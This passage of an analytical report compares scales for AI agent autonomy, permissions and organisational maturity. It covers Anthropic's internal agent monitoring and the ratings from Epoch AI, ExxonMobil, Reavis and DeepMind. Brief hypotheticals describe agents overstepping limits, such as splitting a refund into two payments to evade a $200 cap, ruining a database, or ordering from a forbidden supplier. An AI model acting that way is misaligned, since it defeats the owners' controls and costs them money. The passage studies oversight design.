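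The ratings also depend on people doing what AL4 requires of them. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before an agent takes it, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion actions it checked that month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

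These monitors look for dangerous behaviour and do not measure how carefully the researcher who requested the work reads the result. If she approves results as inattentively as most testers approved commands in Anthropic's permission experiment, her work is closer to AL5 than its rating suggests.

### Automation and the speed of research

An automation level describes only who does the work, so the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months doesn't show that research got faster. *ZGCM-1* likewise notes that its own levels describe autonomy rather than productivity or quality. For example, an agent working at AL4 might need three days and two failed attempts to finish an analysis from a one-line request, while a researcher with a little AI help, working at AL2, might finish the same analysis in an afternoon.

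The work that still needs people would also limit any gain, as Demirer and colleagues concluded about software releases. Suppose the 26% were a share of a research project's time, each step had to wait for the one before, and agents cut the time for their part to zero. The project would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. To double the speed, the laboratory would also have to shorten the work that people direct.

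The nonprofit METR spent about 11 weeks interviewing Anthropic's staff and analysing internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR thought AI's own contribution to R&D probably explained most of the acceleration.

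Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. They also report two reasons why METR might have overstated the result. The acceleration might apply only to tasks that software or a language model can grade, not to messier work. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger.

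METR's estimate makes it more plausible that automation is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it does not confirm the index. METR asked whether progress had accelerated and how much of that was due to AI, not whether Claude rated the tasks correctly. The dates also do not match neatly, because the faster progress is an average since October 2025, yet Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. Either most of the acceleration came after February, or AI was already speeding up research while people directed nearly all of it. In the second case, the share of work at AL4 is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research.

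Other researchers can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but thought it hard to say by exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

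OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends that developers measure the pace of progress by comparing their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in material it has not seen (lower is better). On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. The same research would lower perplexity by the same amount whether people or AI did it, so this measure could show an acceleration but not whether AI caused it.

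### Autonomy and significance in mathematics

Scales for mathematics and science have the related problem that an AI system can produce a result alone without the result being important. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, grades AI involvement in research on five levels, from no AI to fully autonomous research loops. The levels are not mutually exclusive, since a mathematician may use different ones for different tasks in one project.

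At level 3 of *The Agentic Researcher*, "AI as Collaborator", the researcher hands the whole implementation to a coding agent, which edits files, runs commands and revises its work based on the results. This agent is more independent than an AI that "collaborates" on Epoch AI's scale, which works under close direction. If a mathematician asked an agent to write and run a program that searches for counterexamples, and then checked its output, the programming would be at level 3 of *The Agentic Researcher* but probably at AL4 on Epoch AI's scale.

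*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5. At level 0, AI performs only the calculations and searches that someone explicitly requests. At level 3, it chooses experiments, runs them and learns from the results, but only within a question that people have defined. At level 4, it comes up with its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses within a broad field.

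The levels are meant to describe human involvement, not scientific merit, so the paper recommends reporting a discovery's significance separately, along with the system's capability, generality, scale, reliability and risk. The proof that o1-mini found in 43 seconds would rate high on autonomy if the professor only stated the problem, but it might rate low on significance because a human proof already existed. If a mathematician spent a year proving an important conjecture and used AI only to check her algebra, the proof would rate low on autonomy and high on significance.

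## Maturity models and permission levels for organizations

Companies that use AI agents encounter two kinds of numbered scale, which are easy to confuse. A maturity model describes in stages how far an organization has adopted a technology, so its levels apply to the company. A permission scale sets how independently a particular agent may act, regardless of what it could do alone. The online shop with the refund agent could score high on a maturity model because every department uses agents, yet still require an employee to approve each refund. A shop with no AI strategy and a single agent would score low, even if that agent paid refunds without supervision.

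### Maturity models and what their publishers sell

In April 2025, Salesforce, which sells business software and an agent platform called Agentforce, published an Agentic Maturity Model for chief information officers. It has four levels of agent use, plus a level 0 for chatbots and simple assistants.

| Level | What the agents do | Salesforce's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Fixed rules and repetitive tasks | Follow preset rules without reasoning | Answering common questions and resetting passwords |
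| 1: Information retrieval | Find information and recommend actions | Suggesting troubleshooting articles for a support ticket |
| 2: Simple orchestration, single domain | Carry out simple tasks with data from one area | Scheduling meetings and sending follow-up emails |
| 3: Complex orchestration, multiple domains | Coordinate several workflows across departments | Managing sales with data from service tickets and financial reports |
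| 4: Multi-agent orchestration | Work with agents from other systems, under supervision | Processing orders, managing stock and routing customer feedback |

The levels in Salesforce's model describe agents more than companies. In a webinar announcement, Salesforce called the model a guide to adopting agents and described the levels as measuring "agent complexity". But the advice on moving up is for companies. To get from level 1 to level 2, for example, a company should clean up more of its data, set up testing and monitoring, and measure its return on investment. Salesforce does not specify how much of a company's work must be at a level before the company has reached it.

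The shop's fixed refund chain doesn't fit well either. It follows preset rules like Salesforce's level 0 systems, but it pays out money, while those systems only retrieve information.

To support the model, Salesforce quotes two customers, the publisher Wiley and the insurance services company Alpine Intel. Both say the framework helps them plan, but neither reports what happened after moving up a level.

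Microsoft's *Agentic AI adoption maturity model* is more clearly about organizations. It is based on the Capability Maturity Model, which companies have long used to assess how they develop software. A company gets a level from 100 to 500 on each of five "pillars": AI strategy and experience, business strategy, governance and security, technology and data, and organization and culture.

| Level | What is true of the company |
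|---|---|
| 100: Initial | Experiments are unplanned and depend on individuals |
| 200: Repeatable | Teams can repeat some practices, but informally and unevenly |
| 300: Defined | The company has documented standards and governance, and its projects fit its business goals |
| 400: Capable | Agents are part of the company's planning and operations, and teams can expand their use together |
| 500: Efficient | The company is "agent-first" and continuously improves its practices |

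The company's own staff assess it by choosing, for each pillar, the description that best matches what they can observe. Microsoft's *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model* tells them to judge by what is consistently true, not by isolated successes or ambitions. It also warns against combining the pillars into one score, since a company might have excellent technology but nobody in charge of its agents. This avoids the averaging problem that affects many ordinal scales. Microsoft is less careful with the pillars themselves, as the guide's sample chart covers areas such as "value realization" and "operations" that are not among the five.

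In its *Agentic Transformation Patterns Playbook*, Microsoft describes six ways of adopting agents, each with its own target profile, and doesn't expect every company to aim for level 500. A company would therefore need to know what it wants from agents before it could tell whether a low level was a problem.

Microsoft's *Pillar 5* suggests ways to leave level 100, including encouraging staff to explore Microsoft 365 Copilot. A company that already uses a rival's assistant could presumably encourage staff to explore that instead, but a vendor's maturity model can make buying more of the vendor's software look like a stage of development.

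Neither Salesforce's announcement nor Microsoft's overview and guide offers any validation of the levels, such as a study in which independent assessors gave the same company the same level, or one in which companies that moved up did better than similar companies that did not. Microsoft's *Operationalizing Agents at Scale*, a conference presentation from April 2026, nevertheless introduces the model with the phrase "From promising pilots to reliable business impact".

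Microsoft surveyed 500 decision-makers and influencers for a related framework. Microsoft's *Agent Readiness* states that the findings are self-reported and that every organization in the sample had already begun to implement AI strategies and tools. The survey can therefore show what adopters believe about themselves, but not how they compare with companies that don't use AI.

Four partners at the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners developed its "AI agent autonomy scale". It grades agents rather than organizations, although a business reader might come across it alongside maturity models. The article presenting it argues that people often underestimate the good that agents may do. The firm invests in technology companies and could profit from wider adoption, so it has an interest in that conclusion, as Salesforce and Microsoft have in theirs.

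### Adoption and earnings in 2026

If moving up a maturity model reliably made companies more money, one might expect earnings to improve as agents spread. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about both in May and June 2026. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of respondents at organizations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion said their organizations were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at about 22% at smaller organizations.

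Over the same year, the share of respondents who attributed any of their organization's earnings before interest and taxes to AI hardly changed, at 37%. Yet 80% said AI had made them more productive at work.

These figures show that the use of agents at big companies can rise sharply without a visible rise in the share of companies reporting a profit from AI. They do not show that agents fail to pay for themselves, because the 37% covers respondents from organizations of all sizes and every kind of AI, including chatbots. It also counts any positive effect, however small, so a company whose gain from AI rose from 1% of earnings to 4% would count the same in both years.

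The shop could lose money on an agent even if its clerks truthfully say that it makes them more productive. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a month and the agent saves staff six minutes on each. That is 100 hours, worth $2,500 at $25 an hour. If the agent costs $1,500 a month to run and pays $1,200 in refunds it should have refused, the shop loses $200 a month. The $2,500 is a saving only if the shop pays for fewer hours or has other useful work for its staff.

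The survey also contains evidence that favours greater adoption. Tinkoff and colleagues identify "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI and call its value significant. Their organizations are more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most business functions. Nearly three-quarters of them have fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest, which fits Microsoft's view that technology alone is not enough.

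But this group consists of only 92 respondents, chosen because they reported good results. Their organizations also spend more on AI, which is easier for a company that is already doing well. The survey cannot separate the effect of scaling agents from the effects of money and better management. The respondents judged their own organizations' results, and McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI.

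"Scaling" also does not measure how much autonomy the agents have. McKinsey defined agents as systems that can plan and execute several steps autonomously, but a company could use such agents in every department and still approve each action.

### ExxonMobil's capability and permission levels

*Separating Capability from Permission*, a paper by six ExxonMobil employees, uses two scales to determine how much a company's agent may do. The first grades what a system can do and sets an upper limit on what the company may allow.

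| Capability level | What the system can do | Comparable role | Highest level allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Recognizes patterns or does simple reasoning when called | Tool | A1 |
| C2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Adviser | A2 |
| C3 | Plans and uses tools to finish tasks that people define, such as analysing a dataset | Junior operator | A3 |
| C4 | Works out and completes open-ended work from a goal, such as producing a market report | Senior operator | A4 |
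| C5 | Runs a whole operation, monitors it and adapts | Plant manager | A5 |

The second scale sets how much of that ability the system may use.

| Allowed level | The person's part | What the system may do | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: Hands on | Calls the system for each task | One limited task at a time | A mistake in one task, which the person corrects |
| A2: Instructions on | Asks for advice, then does the work | Recommend, but not act | Bad advice |
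| A3: Eyes on | Supervises | Multi-step work in which actions need approval, can be undone or have another safeguard | An unwanted action |
| A4: Mind on | Sets goals and limits, and handles exceptions | Open-ended work, including irreversible actions, without approval of each step | A badly designed goal or limit |
| A5: Mind off | Sets policies in advance | Make and carry out decisions within those policies | A failure of governance |

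A review moves from the first scale to the second in these steps:

1. Reviewers grade the capability of the whole system. Several C3 agents that work together may form a C4 system.
2. The capability level determines the highest permission they can consider.
3. They weigh the possible harm, whether actions can be undone, who is accountable and what safeguards exist, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.
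4. If it is not, they consider a lower level, ending at A1.
5. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system needs a redesign before anyone uses it.

ExxonMobil uses its existing risk questionnaires for the third step and advises other companies to use their own. The paper does not include the questionnaires, so another company that adopted the levels could reach different decisions from ExxonMobil's about an identical agent.

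Two of ExxonMobil's own systems illustrate the process. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent sends a request such as "find and fix data gaps" to other agents, which locate each gap, diagnose its cause and start a job to fill it. The company rated the system C4 but runs it at A3, because an unchecked repair could corrupt data that other systems depend on. It also considered A2 workable. At that level, the system would recommend repairs and people would carry them out. Moving between A2 and A3 would not require a new capability rating.

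The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year on oil and gas wells. It can search databases, read drawings and calculate equipment sizes, so it is rated C3. ExxonMobil allows it only to give advice, at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is installed in a well. Engineers also know things that are not in the reports, and they often have no independent record to check the system's answer against.

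Both systems therefore run one level below their limits, although the paper says they need not. It predicts that most agents will run at A1 to A3. It treats the gap between capability and permission as a choice, so running a C4 system at A3 does not mean the system is immature or due for a higher level.

The capability levels describe kinds of ability without requiring a success rate. An agent that can plan a market report might be C4 whether it produces a good one 95% of the time or half the time. Reliability is assessed only in the risk review. The developers of the data-repair system limited each agent's chain of reasoning to three or four steps because language models are less reliable over longer chains, but the C4 rating does not show this limitation.

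The permission levels are also not quite in order of power. An agent at A1 may carry out a small task when a person calls it, while an agent at A2 is not allowed to act. For example, an agent that paid a $20 refund when a clerk pressed a button would fit A1. An agent that only told the clerk whether to pay it would be one level higher, at A2, despite having less power over the shop's money.

The paper claims the two deployments show that the framework manages risk effectively, but it reports no accident rates, comparisons or tests of whether different reviewers agree. The deployments show only that reviewers can apply the levels to real systems. The authors plan to study how judgements vary as more projects go through the process.

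### Other permission scales

In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (January 2026), Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, proposes a permission scale with six levels modelled on those for driving automation. He calls it an invitation to a conversation and says he is unsure whether it is worth developing. He distinguishes it from the Alliance's planned maturity model for AI security, which would assess whether a company has the policies and skills to manage agents at each level.

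*AI-GRACE* (2026) has five "Risk-Aligned Independence Levels", which summarize a more detailed statement of what an agent may do and which accounts, data and tools it may use. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) defines levels A0 to A4 for agents that trade shares, and does not claim that they suit other work. Liu and colleagues instead adopt the five user roles of Feng and colleagues.

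| What the agent may do | ExxonMobil | Reavis | *AI-GRACE* | Shajari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe or present information | A1 | 0 | 0 | A0 |
| Recommend an action | A2 | 0 | 1 | A1 |
| Act once a person approves each action | A3 | 1 | 2 | A2 |
| Carry out a plan that a person approved as a whole | A3 or A4 | 2 | No separate level | No separate level |
| Act alone within set limits | A3 if actions can be undone or have safeguards, otherwise A4 | 3 | 3 | A3 |
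| Work across a broad area under monitoring | A4 | 4 | 4 | No separate level |
| Delegate to other agents | No separate level | No separate level | 4, if it coordinates broader tasks | A4 |
| Set its own goals | Not covered | 5 | Not covered | Not covered |

ExxonMobil and Shajari both have a level called A3, but a system at ExxonMobil's A3 may need approval for every important action, while a system at Shajari's A3 trades without approval.

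Reavis ties each level to the seniority of whoever must approve it. A business owner could approve level 1, level 2 would also need the security team's approval, level 3 a formal review board's, and level 4 an executive's written acceptance of the risk. Reviews might be annual at level 1 and weekly at level 4. He considers level 5 unsuitable for companies today because the controls it would need do not exist.

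He also insists that software enforce the limits. If a company forbids an agent to touch its live systems but lets it keep the password, the rule works only if the agent follows it. Under his proposal, a separate component would check each action and could block it or send it to a person. An agent might also drop from level 3 to level 1 automatically during a security incident.

In Shajari's more detailed account of changing permissions, the owner of a trading agent sets a ceiling on its authority, and the system works out how much of that authority current evidence supports. If the agent passed its tests in calm markets but prices then begin to swing wildly, those tests no longer show that it can trade safely alone. The system might lower its trading limit or require approval, even though the agent has not changed.

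An approved order can also become outdated while it waits in a queue, if the system reduces the agent's limit before the order goes out. Each approval carries the version number of the authority under which it was given. If the system approved the order under version 41 and the current version is 42, the software rejects the order, and the agent must request approval again.

In Shajari's scheme, the autonomy level is one of eleven parts of an agent's authority, which also include financial limits and the accounts the agent may use. A change can widen one part and narrow another, for example by allowing larger orders in fewer companies, so a single rising number could not describe it. Shajari explicitly rejects treating authority as a steadily increasing measure of an agent's maturity.

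His software passed its tests, but he designed both the system and the tests, which used a simulated broker. The tests covered reducing an agent's authority and restoring it afterwards, but not gradually increasing it as the agent proved itself, which a company hoping to move up a level would most want to know about. He has also applied for patents on parts of the method.

### A refund limit at the shop

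Suppose the shop's refund agent can handle a complaint from start to finish, but the shop lets it pay only up to $200 by itself. For anything larger, it prepares the refund and explains its reasons, and a clerk decides.

On ExxonMobil's first scale, the agent would probably be C3, since it plans and uses tools to finish a task the shop has defined. Its highest permission is therefore A3. Small refunds are hard to recover once paid, so they fit A3 only with another safeguard, such as a $2,000 daily limit on what the agent can pay. Large refunds are also at A3 if the agent pays them after the clerk approves, but at A2 if the clerk has to pay them herself.

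Reavis would put the arrangement at level 3, where an agent acts within boundaries and refers everything else to a person. His example is an agent that can approve expenses up to $1,000. The large refunds alone would be at his level 1 if the agent paid them after approval and level 0 if the clerk paid them. By analogy with Shajari's trading levels, small refunds would be at A3 and large ones at A2 or A1. Shajari gives a similar rule in which orders above $20,000 are treated as pending rather than refused while they wait for human approval.

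The $200 limit has to apply to more than a single payment, because an agent asked to refund a $390 coffee machine could otherwise pay $195 twice. *AI-GRACE* has the company consider the sequence of actions and the total exposure as well as each action. The shop could set its payment software to add up all refunds for an order and require a clerk's approval for any that would take the total above $200.

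Suppose 950 of the shop's 1,000 monthly refunds are below the limit and average $40, while the other 50 are above it and average $600. The clerk then checks only 5% of the refunds, which make up 44% of the money refunded. At three minutes each, the checks take her two and a half hours a month and cost the shop $62.50.

Removing the limit would raise the agent's autonomy and save that $62.50. It would also leave $30,000 of refunds unchecked, and one wrong $600 payment that she would have caught would cost almost ten times the saving. The limit is worth its cost only if she reads the requests, but most testers in Anthropic's permission experiment approved a dangerous command.

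## Where the scales mix capability, generality and autonomy

ExxonMobil uses separate scales for what a system can do and what it is allowed to do. Most other publishers use a single scale, and several of these scales combine ability with independence or generality. Lassiter and Bent point out that even scales described as levels of autonomy focus on different things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel focus on the tasks an agent performs, Google DeepMind on the AI's role, and Feng and colleagues on the user's role.

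| Scale | What it grades | What rises between levels | Can a change of settings alone move a system? | Documented users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's performance levels | Ability compared with people, in narrow or general systems | The share of skilled people the system matches or beats | No | DeepMind researchers, in a safety plan and later reports |
| Google DeepMind's autonomy levels | How a person and an AI share a task | The AI's part in the work | Yes | Researchers who compare scales |
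| OpenAI's stages | The kind of work AI can do | A different ability at each stage | Not through permissions, though new tools could | OpenAI's executives |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The agent's independence from its user | Yes | The AI Agent Index and the TrustX risk framework |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control of the program | The decisions a developer leaves to the model | Not through approvals, though stopping it from running code could | Hugging Face, which teaches a similar table |
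| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Four dimensions of agency | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity or generality, each separately | Yes for autonomy, while new tools can raise the others | Researchers who borrow parts of it |
| Presgraves | Self-direction, with and without a user present | Independence from instructions and triggers | Partly: a schedule can earn level 2 but not level 4 | Presgraves |
| Shapiro's levels | How a team produces software | The work the team hands to AI | No, because people must also change how much code they read | Willison, who discusses a team at StrongDM |
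| Epoch AI's levels | The automation of one research task | The AI's share of the task | Yes, if the AI can already do the task | Anthropic |
| Salesforce's maturity model | The agents a company uses | The complexity of those agents | No | Wiley and Alpine Intel |
| ExxonMobil's capability levels | What a system can do | How open-ended its work can be | No | ExxonMobil |
| ExxonMobil's permission levels | What the company allows | The system's freedom to act | Yes | ExxonMobil |

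The fourth column shows what can be inferred from a system's level. If a developer can raise the level by switching off an approval prompt, the level is not evidence of what the system can do. In half of the rows, the last column lists only the people or company that created the scale. Anthropic's use of Epoch AI's levels is the clearest example of a scale being used by anyone else.

Two lesser-known scales mix these properties more heavily. The 2025 survey *Generative to Agentic AI* lists five "autonomy levels" that are types of technology. Level 0 is classical machine learning, which does the narrow tasks it was explicitly trained for. Level 1 is generative AI, which does simple tasks on direct instruction, and the other three are kinds of agentic AI. A spam filter built with classical machine learning would be at level 0, "No Autonomy", even if it deleted messages without human review.

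*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) scores autonomy separately, but a system's overall level can rise as that score falls. The lowest level, fixed automation, requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted work, while the next level requires only 0.5. Agents at that next level rank higher because they must also handle at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions change slightly, whereas scripts fail under such changes.

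### The same words for different roles

In Google DeepMind's table, the "consultant" is the AI, which does substantial work only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale it is the user, who gives advice while the agent plans and does most of the work. DeepMind's order is tool, consultant, collaborator, and Feng and colleagues' is operator, collaborator, consultant. Both orders run from less AI independence to more, because a consultant does less of the work than a collaborator, whether the consultant is the AI or the user.

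A hospital whose contract limits an AI system to "consultant level" could therefore get either of two very different products. Under DeepMind's definition, the system might summarize a patient's records when a doctor asks. Under the other definition, it could plan and book a series of tests, and ask the doctor which symptoms worry her most.

DeepMind's Collaborator is an equal partner. At Epoch AI's AL3, which is called "Collaborates", the AI works under close human direction.

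DeepMind uses "agent" for its highest level of autonomy, while OpenAI uses it for its middle stage, below Innovators and Organizations. Feng and colleagues call every system on their scale an agent, including one that does nothing until its user asks. Lassiter and Bent note that DeepMind's usage differs from the word's historical use, since most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

They also report, citing a 2025 paper by Jovanović and Campbell, that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Yet Feng and colleagues had placed two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at level 5, which they call fully autonomous. Both claims could be true if the first is about a broad range of tasks and the second is about the job an agent was built for. Voyager can play Minecraft without a user's help, but that doesn't mean it could work alone on whatever a person asked.

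"Generality" is just as unsettled. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings of the word in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it handles, and whether it is tested on data it did not see in training. A program that predicts the shapes of unfamiliar proteins but can do nothing else is general in the last sense and narrow in the first.

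### Three systems on the scales

Three very different systems show where the scales stop being useful. The first is AlphaFold, which Morris and colleagues rate above the world's top scientists at predicting a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Biologists use it as a tool in the everyday sense.

The second is a short script that copies an office's files to another computer at 2 a.m. every day. It contains no AI, and nobody watches it run. The third is Claude Code, first with a person approving every action, then in auto mode, where a classifier checks the actions instead.

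The table also includes four levels of "action autonomy" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Lassiter and Bent reprint. A system at the lowest level only makes recommendations. At the second level it acts if a person approves, at the third it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest it acts without any human involvement.

The placings are approximate and follow each scale's published wording.

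| Scale | AlphaFold | Backup script | Claude Code, manual approval | Claude Code, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's performance levels | 5, narrow | 0, narrow | 1, general | 1, general |
| Google DeepMind's autonomy levels | 1, 2 or 4, depending on the task | **No answer:** level 0 is for work that a person does | 2 to 4, depending on who leads | 4 or 5 |
| OpenAI's stages | **No answer:** fits stage 4 but not stage 1 | **No answer:** not AI | 3, by the short description | 3, by the short description |
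| Feng and colleagues | **No answer:** takes no actions | **No answer:** not AI | 1 if the user plans the work, otherwise **no answer** | 4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Simple processor | **No answer:** contains no model | Fully autonomous agent | Fully autonomous agent |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Generality 1, the rest unclear | **No answer:** not AI | Autonomy 1 or 2 | Autonomy 3, the rest unchanged |
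| Presgraves | 0 or 1 | 2 | Averages of 2.29 active and 0.57 ambient | **No answer:** no separate rating for this setting |
| OECD | No-action | High-action | Low-action | Medium-action |
| Shapiro's levels | **No answer:** does not write software | **No answer:** does not write software | **No answer** without knowing how much code people read | **No answer** without knowing how much code people read |
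| Epoch AI's levels | **No answer:** outside AI research | AL0, if it serves AI research | AL3 or AL4 | AL4 |
| ExxonMobil's two scales | Probably C1, so at most A1 | **No answer:** not AI | C3, at A3 | C3, at A3 with safeguards |

Salesforce's maturity model is missing because its levels, as far as they apply to companies, do not settle where a single system belongs.

AlphaFold is at the top of DeepMind's performance scale but probably at the bottom of ExxonMobil's capability scale. DeepMind grades how well a system does its task compared with people, while ExxonMobil grades the kind of work the system can do. ExxonMobil's lowest level, C1, covers systems that recognize patterns when called, and a system that does only this stays at C1 however accurate it becomes.

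AlphaFold's level on DeepMind's autonomy table depends on what counts as the task. Morris and colleagues give protein folding as an example of level 4, where the AI leads. But a biologist who submits a sequence and decides what to do with the result is leading her own study. She calls on AlphaFold for a substantial piece of that work, which fits level 2, Consultant. If prediction is a routine part of her study, she might call AlphaFold a Tool, though that level is meant for "mundane" parts of a task and few people can predict protein structures at all.

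The script is the most independent of the three systems, but most of the scales have no level that fits it. DeepMind's level 0, "No AI", describes a person doing everything, but nobody does anything while the script runs. Presgraves puts scheduled work, and therefore the script, at level 2. Claude Code's highest level on any dimension is also 2 when its user is away.

Only DeepMind's performance levels and the OECD's levels give a rating in every column. DeepMind's levels rank the script lowest, while the OECD's rank it highest. The OECD's levels don't account for how difficult the work is, whether the system contains AI, or how many other tasks it can do. This makes them easy to apply, but the script's level gives little indication of what would happen if its owner gave it a new task.

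Moving Claude Code to auto mode changes its place on scales that depend on the user's involvement, including DeepMind's autonomy scale and the scales from Feng and colleagues and the OECD. Its DeepMind performance level, OpenAI stage and level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale stay the same. Its ExxonMobil permission level may also stay the same, because A3 covers both actions that need approval and actions with another safeguard.

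### Whether autonomy depends on capability

Morris and colleagues write that greater capability "unlocks" new ways for people and AI to work together but does not determine which one people choose. Feng and colleagues write that a developer can design autonomy independently of capability. The two views agree about capable systems, since under both a developer can make such an agent ask before every step.

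Morris and colleagues at DeepMind use their table to predict which arrangements people could successfully deploy and adopt, while Feng and colleagues' levels describe the arrangement a developer has built. An agent that has no way to ask for help is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale even if it ruins a database. In Morris and colleagues' framework, that failure could mean that somebody used a form of interaction before the agent was good enough for it.

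The scales conflict over weak systems with simple jobs. Feng and colleagues say that an agent of modest ability can work autonomously on a simple, well-scoped task. But in the table by Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, full autonomy becomes likely only with Exceptional AGI or artificial superintelligence, and the table lists no narrow systems at that level of autonomy. Morris and colleagues class some programs that detect toxic comments as Competent Narrow AI, which they predict is likely to succeed as a Tool and may succeed as a Consultant.

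A newspaper could let such a program hide abusive comments overnight, with no moderator on duty, and be satisfied with the results. If that counts as full autonomy, DeepMind's prediction is wrong for this case. If it doesn't, "fully autonomous" must mean working alone on a wide range of tasks, so the autonomy scale also measures generality. DeepMind's example of level 5, an autonomous personal assistant, suggests the second reading. Morris and colleagues accept that uneven abilities may allow more autonomy for particular tasks, but they are discussing general systems.

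Feng and colleagues' own proposed test also makes the level depend partly on capability. Their assisted evaluation finds the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a set success rate. Suppose that rate is 90%, and an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks alone, 80% with a user who only approves or refuses its actions, and 92% with a user who also gives advice. The agent is at level 3. If its developer then installs a better model that succeeds on 85% of tasks alone and 93% with approvals, the agent moves to level 4, even though the developer didn't change how it interacts with its user.

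A developer can still treat autonomy as a design decision, but this test would not measure that decision alone. Lassiter and Bent argue that most evaluations of autonomy have the same weakness because they rely on capability benchmarks. They agree with Feng and colleagues that an evaluation should also measure how much user involvement an agent requests.

OpenAI's stages combine capability and autonomy most closely. A stage 3 Agent must be able to act on a user's behalf, for several days according to the longer description, so it needs both skill and some independence. The stage is less clear when a model could work for days but its developer lets it only answer questions, though the word "can" in OpenAI's description suggests that the model is still at stage 3.

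Presgraves interprets the stages as measuring the most complex tasks a system can perform. This interpretation does not specify how much people supervise the system, so the stages do not conflict with Feng and colleagues' levels. They would conflict only if the order of the stages meant that systems should become more independent as they improve, because Feng and colleagues think a strong model can be useful at any level of autonomy.

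Both arguments seem partly right. Capability limits how much autonomy a system can have on a given task and still do it well. But the system's owner decides how much autonomy it actually has, and may cautiously allow less than that limit or carelessly allow more.

### Aligned behaviour at DeepMind's top level

Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at autonomy level 5 is aligned, meaning it acts as people intend. Yet their table lists misalignment among the risks that level 5 introduces. If the definition of level 5 required alignment, a misaligned system could not be at that level, so misalignment could not be one of its risks.

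The table makes more sense if aligned behaviour is a condition for success. People would give an agent full autonomy because they expected it to behave as intended, and the risk is that they would be wrong. This reading is also more useful for investigating accidents. If an unsupervised purchasing agent spent a month ordering from a supplier its owner had told it to avoid, an investigator would need a level that described the agent's independence regardless of its behaviour.

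Morris and colleagues also expect a level 5 Agent to know when to consult people, whereas a level 5 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale has no way to consult its user. A personal assistant that worked alone for weeks but asked before selling its owner's house could meet Morris and colleagues' description of an Agent, but it would be at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. If it lost the ability to ask, it could reach level 5 on that scale but would no longer meet Morris and colleagues' description.

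### "Highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This combines autonomy, performance and generality, and measures generality by how much economically valuable work a system can do. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. They also note that OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, which suggests to them that the company did not mean to include physical work.

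"Highly autonomous" could describe what a system can do alone or how it operates in practice. Suppose a system outperforms people at most jobs, but its owner has an employee approve every action. It could already be an AGI under the first reading, but it is not one under the second, although removing the approval step might make it one.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no condition about autonomy. Under this definition, changing the approval setting could not turn a system into AGI, though it might under OpenAI's other definition.

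Aguilera Briones grades definitions of AGI on five criteria. One is how clearly they specify whether a system must set its own goals, need not, or can do so to different degrees. A definition can score well even if it includes systems that act only when prompted, as long as it is explicit about this. He grades the charter as "partial" here because replacing a worker implies some autonomy that the definition does not spell out.

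This explanation overlooks the words "highly autonomous", which explicitly require autonomy. A grade of "partial" is still reasonable because the phrase doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough or whether a system must choose its own goals. Aguilera Briones also grades the charter as partial on the other four criteria, which include generality and whether evaluators could agree on the result of a test.

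More recently, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argued that people's role in setting direction becomes more important as AI becomes more capable. This fits the charter if "highly autonomous" means that a system can work alone toward goals that people choose, but fits poorly if it means that a system sets its own direction.

OpenAI may also be giving the definition less weight. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles focus more on the present and less on a future AGI than its charter did. OpenAI says in *Our principles* that it is prepared to update its positions as it learns more.

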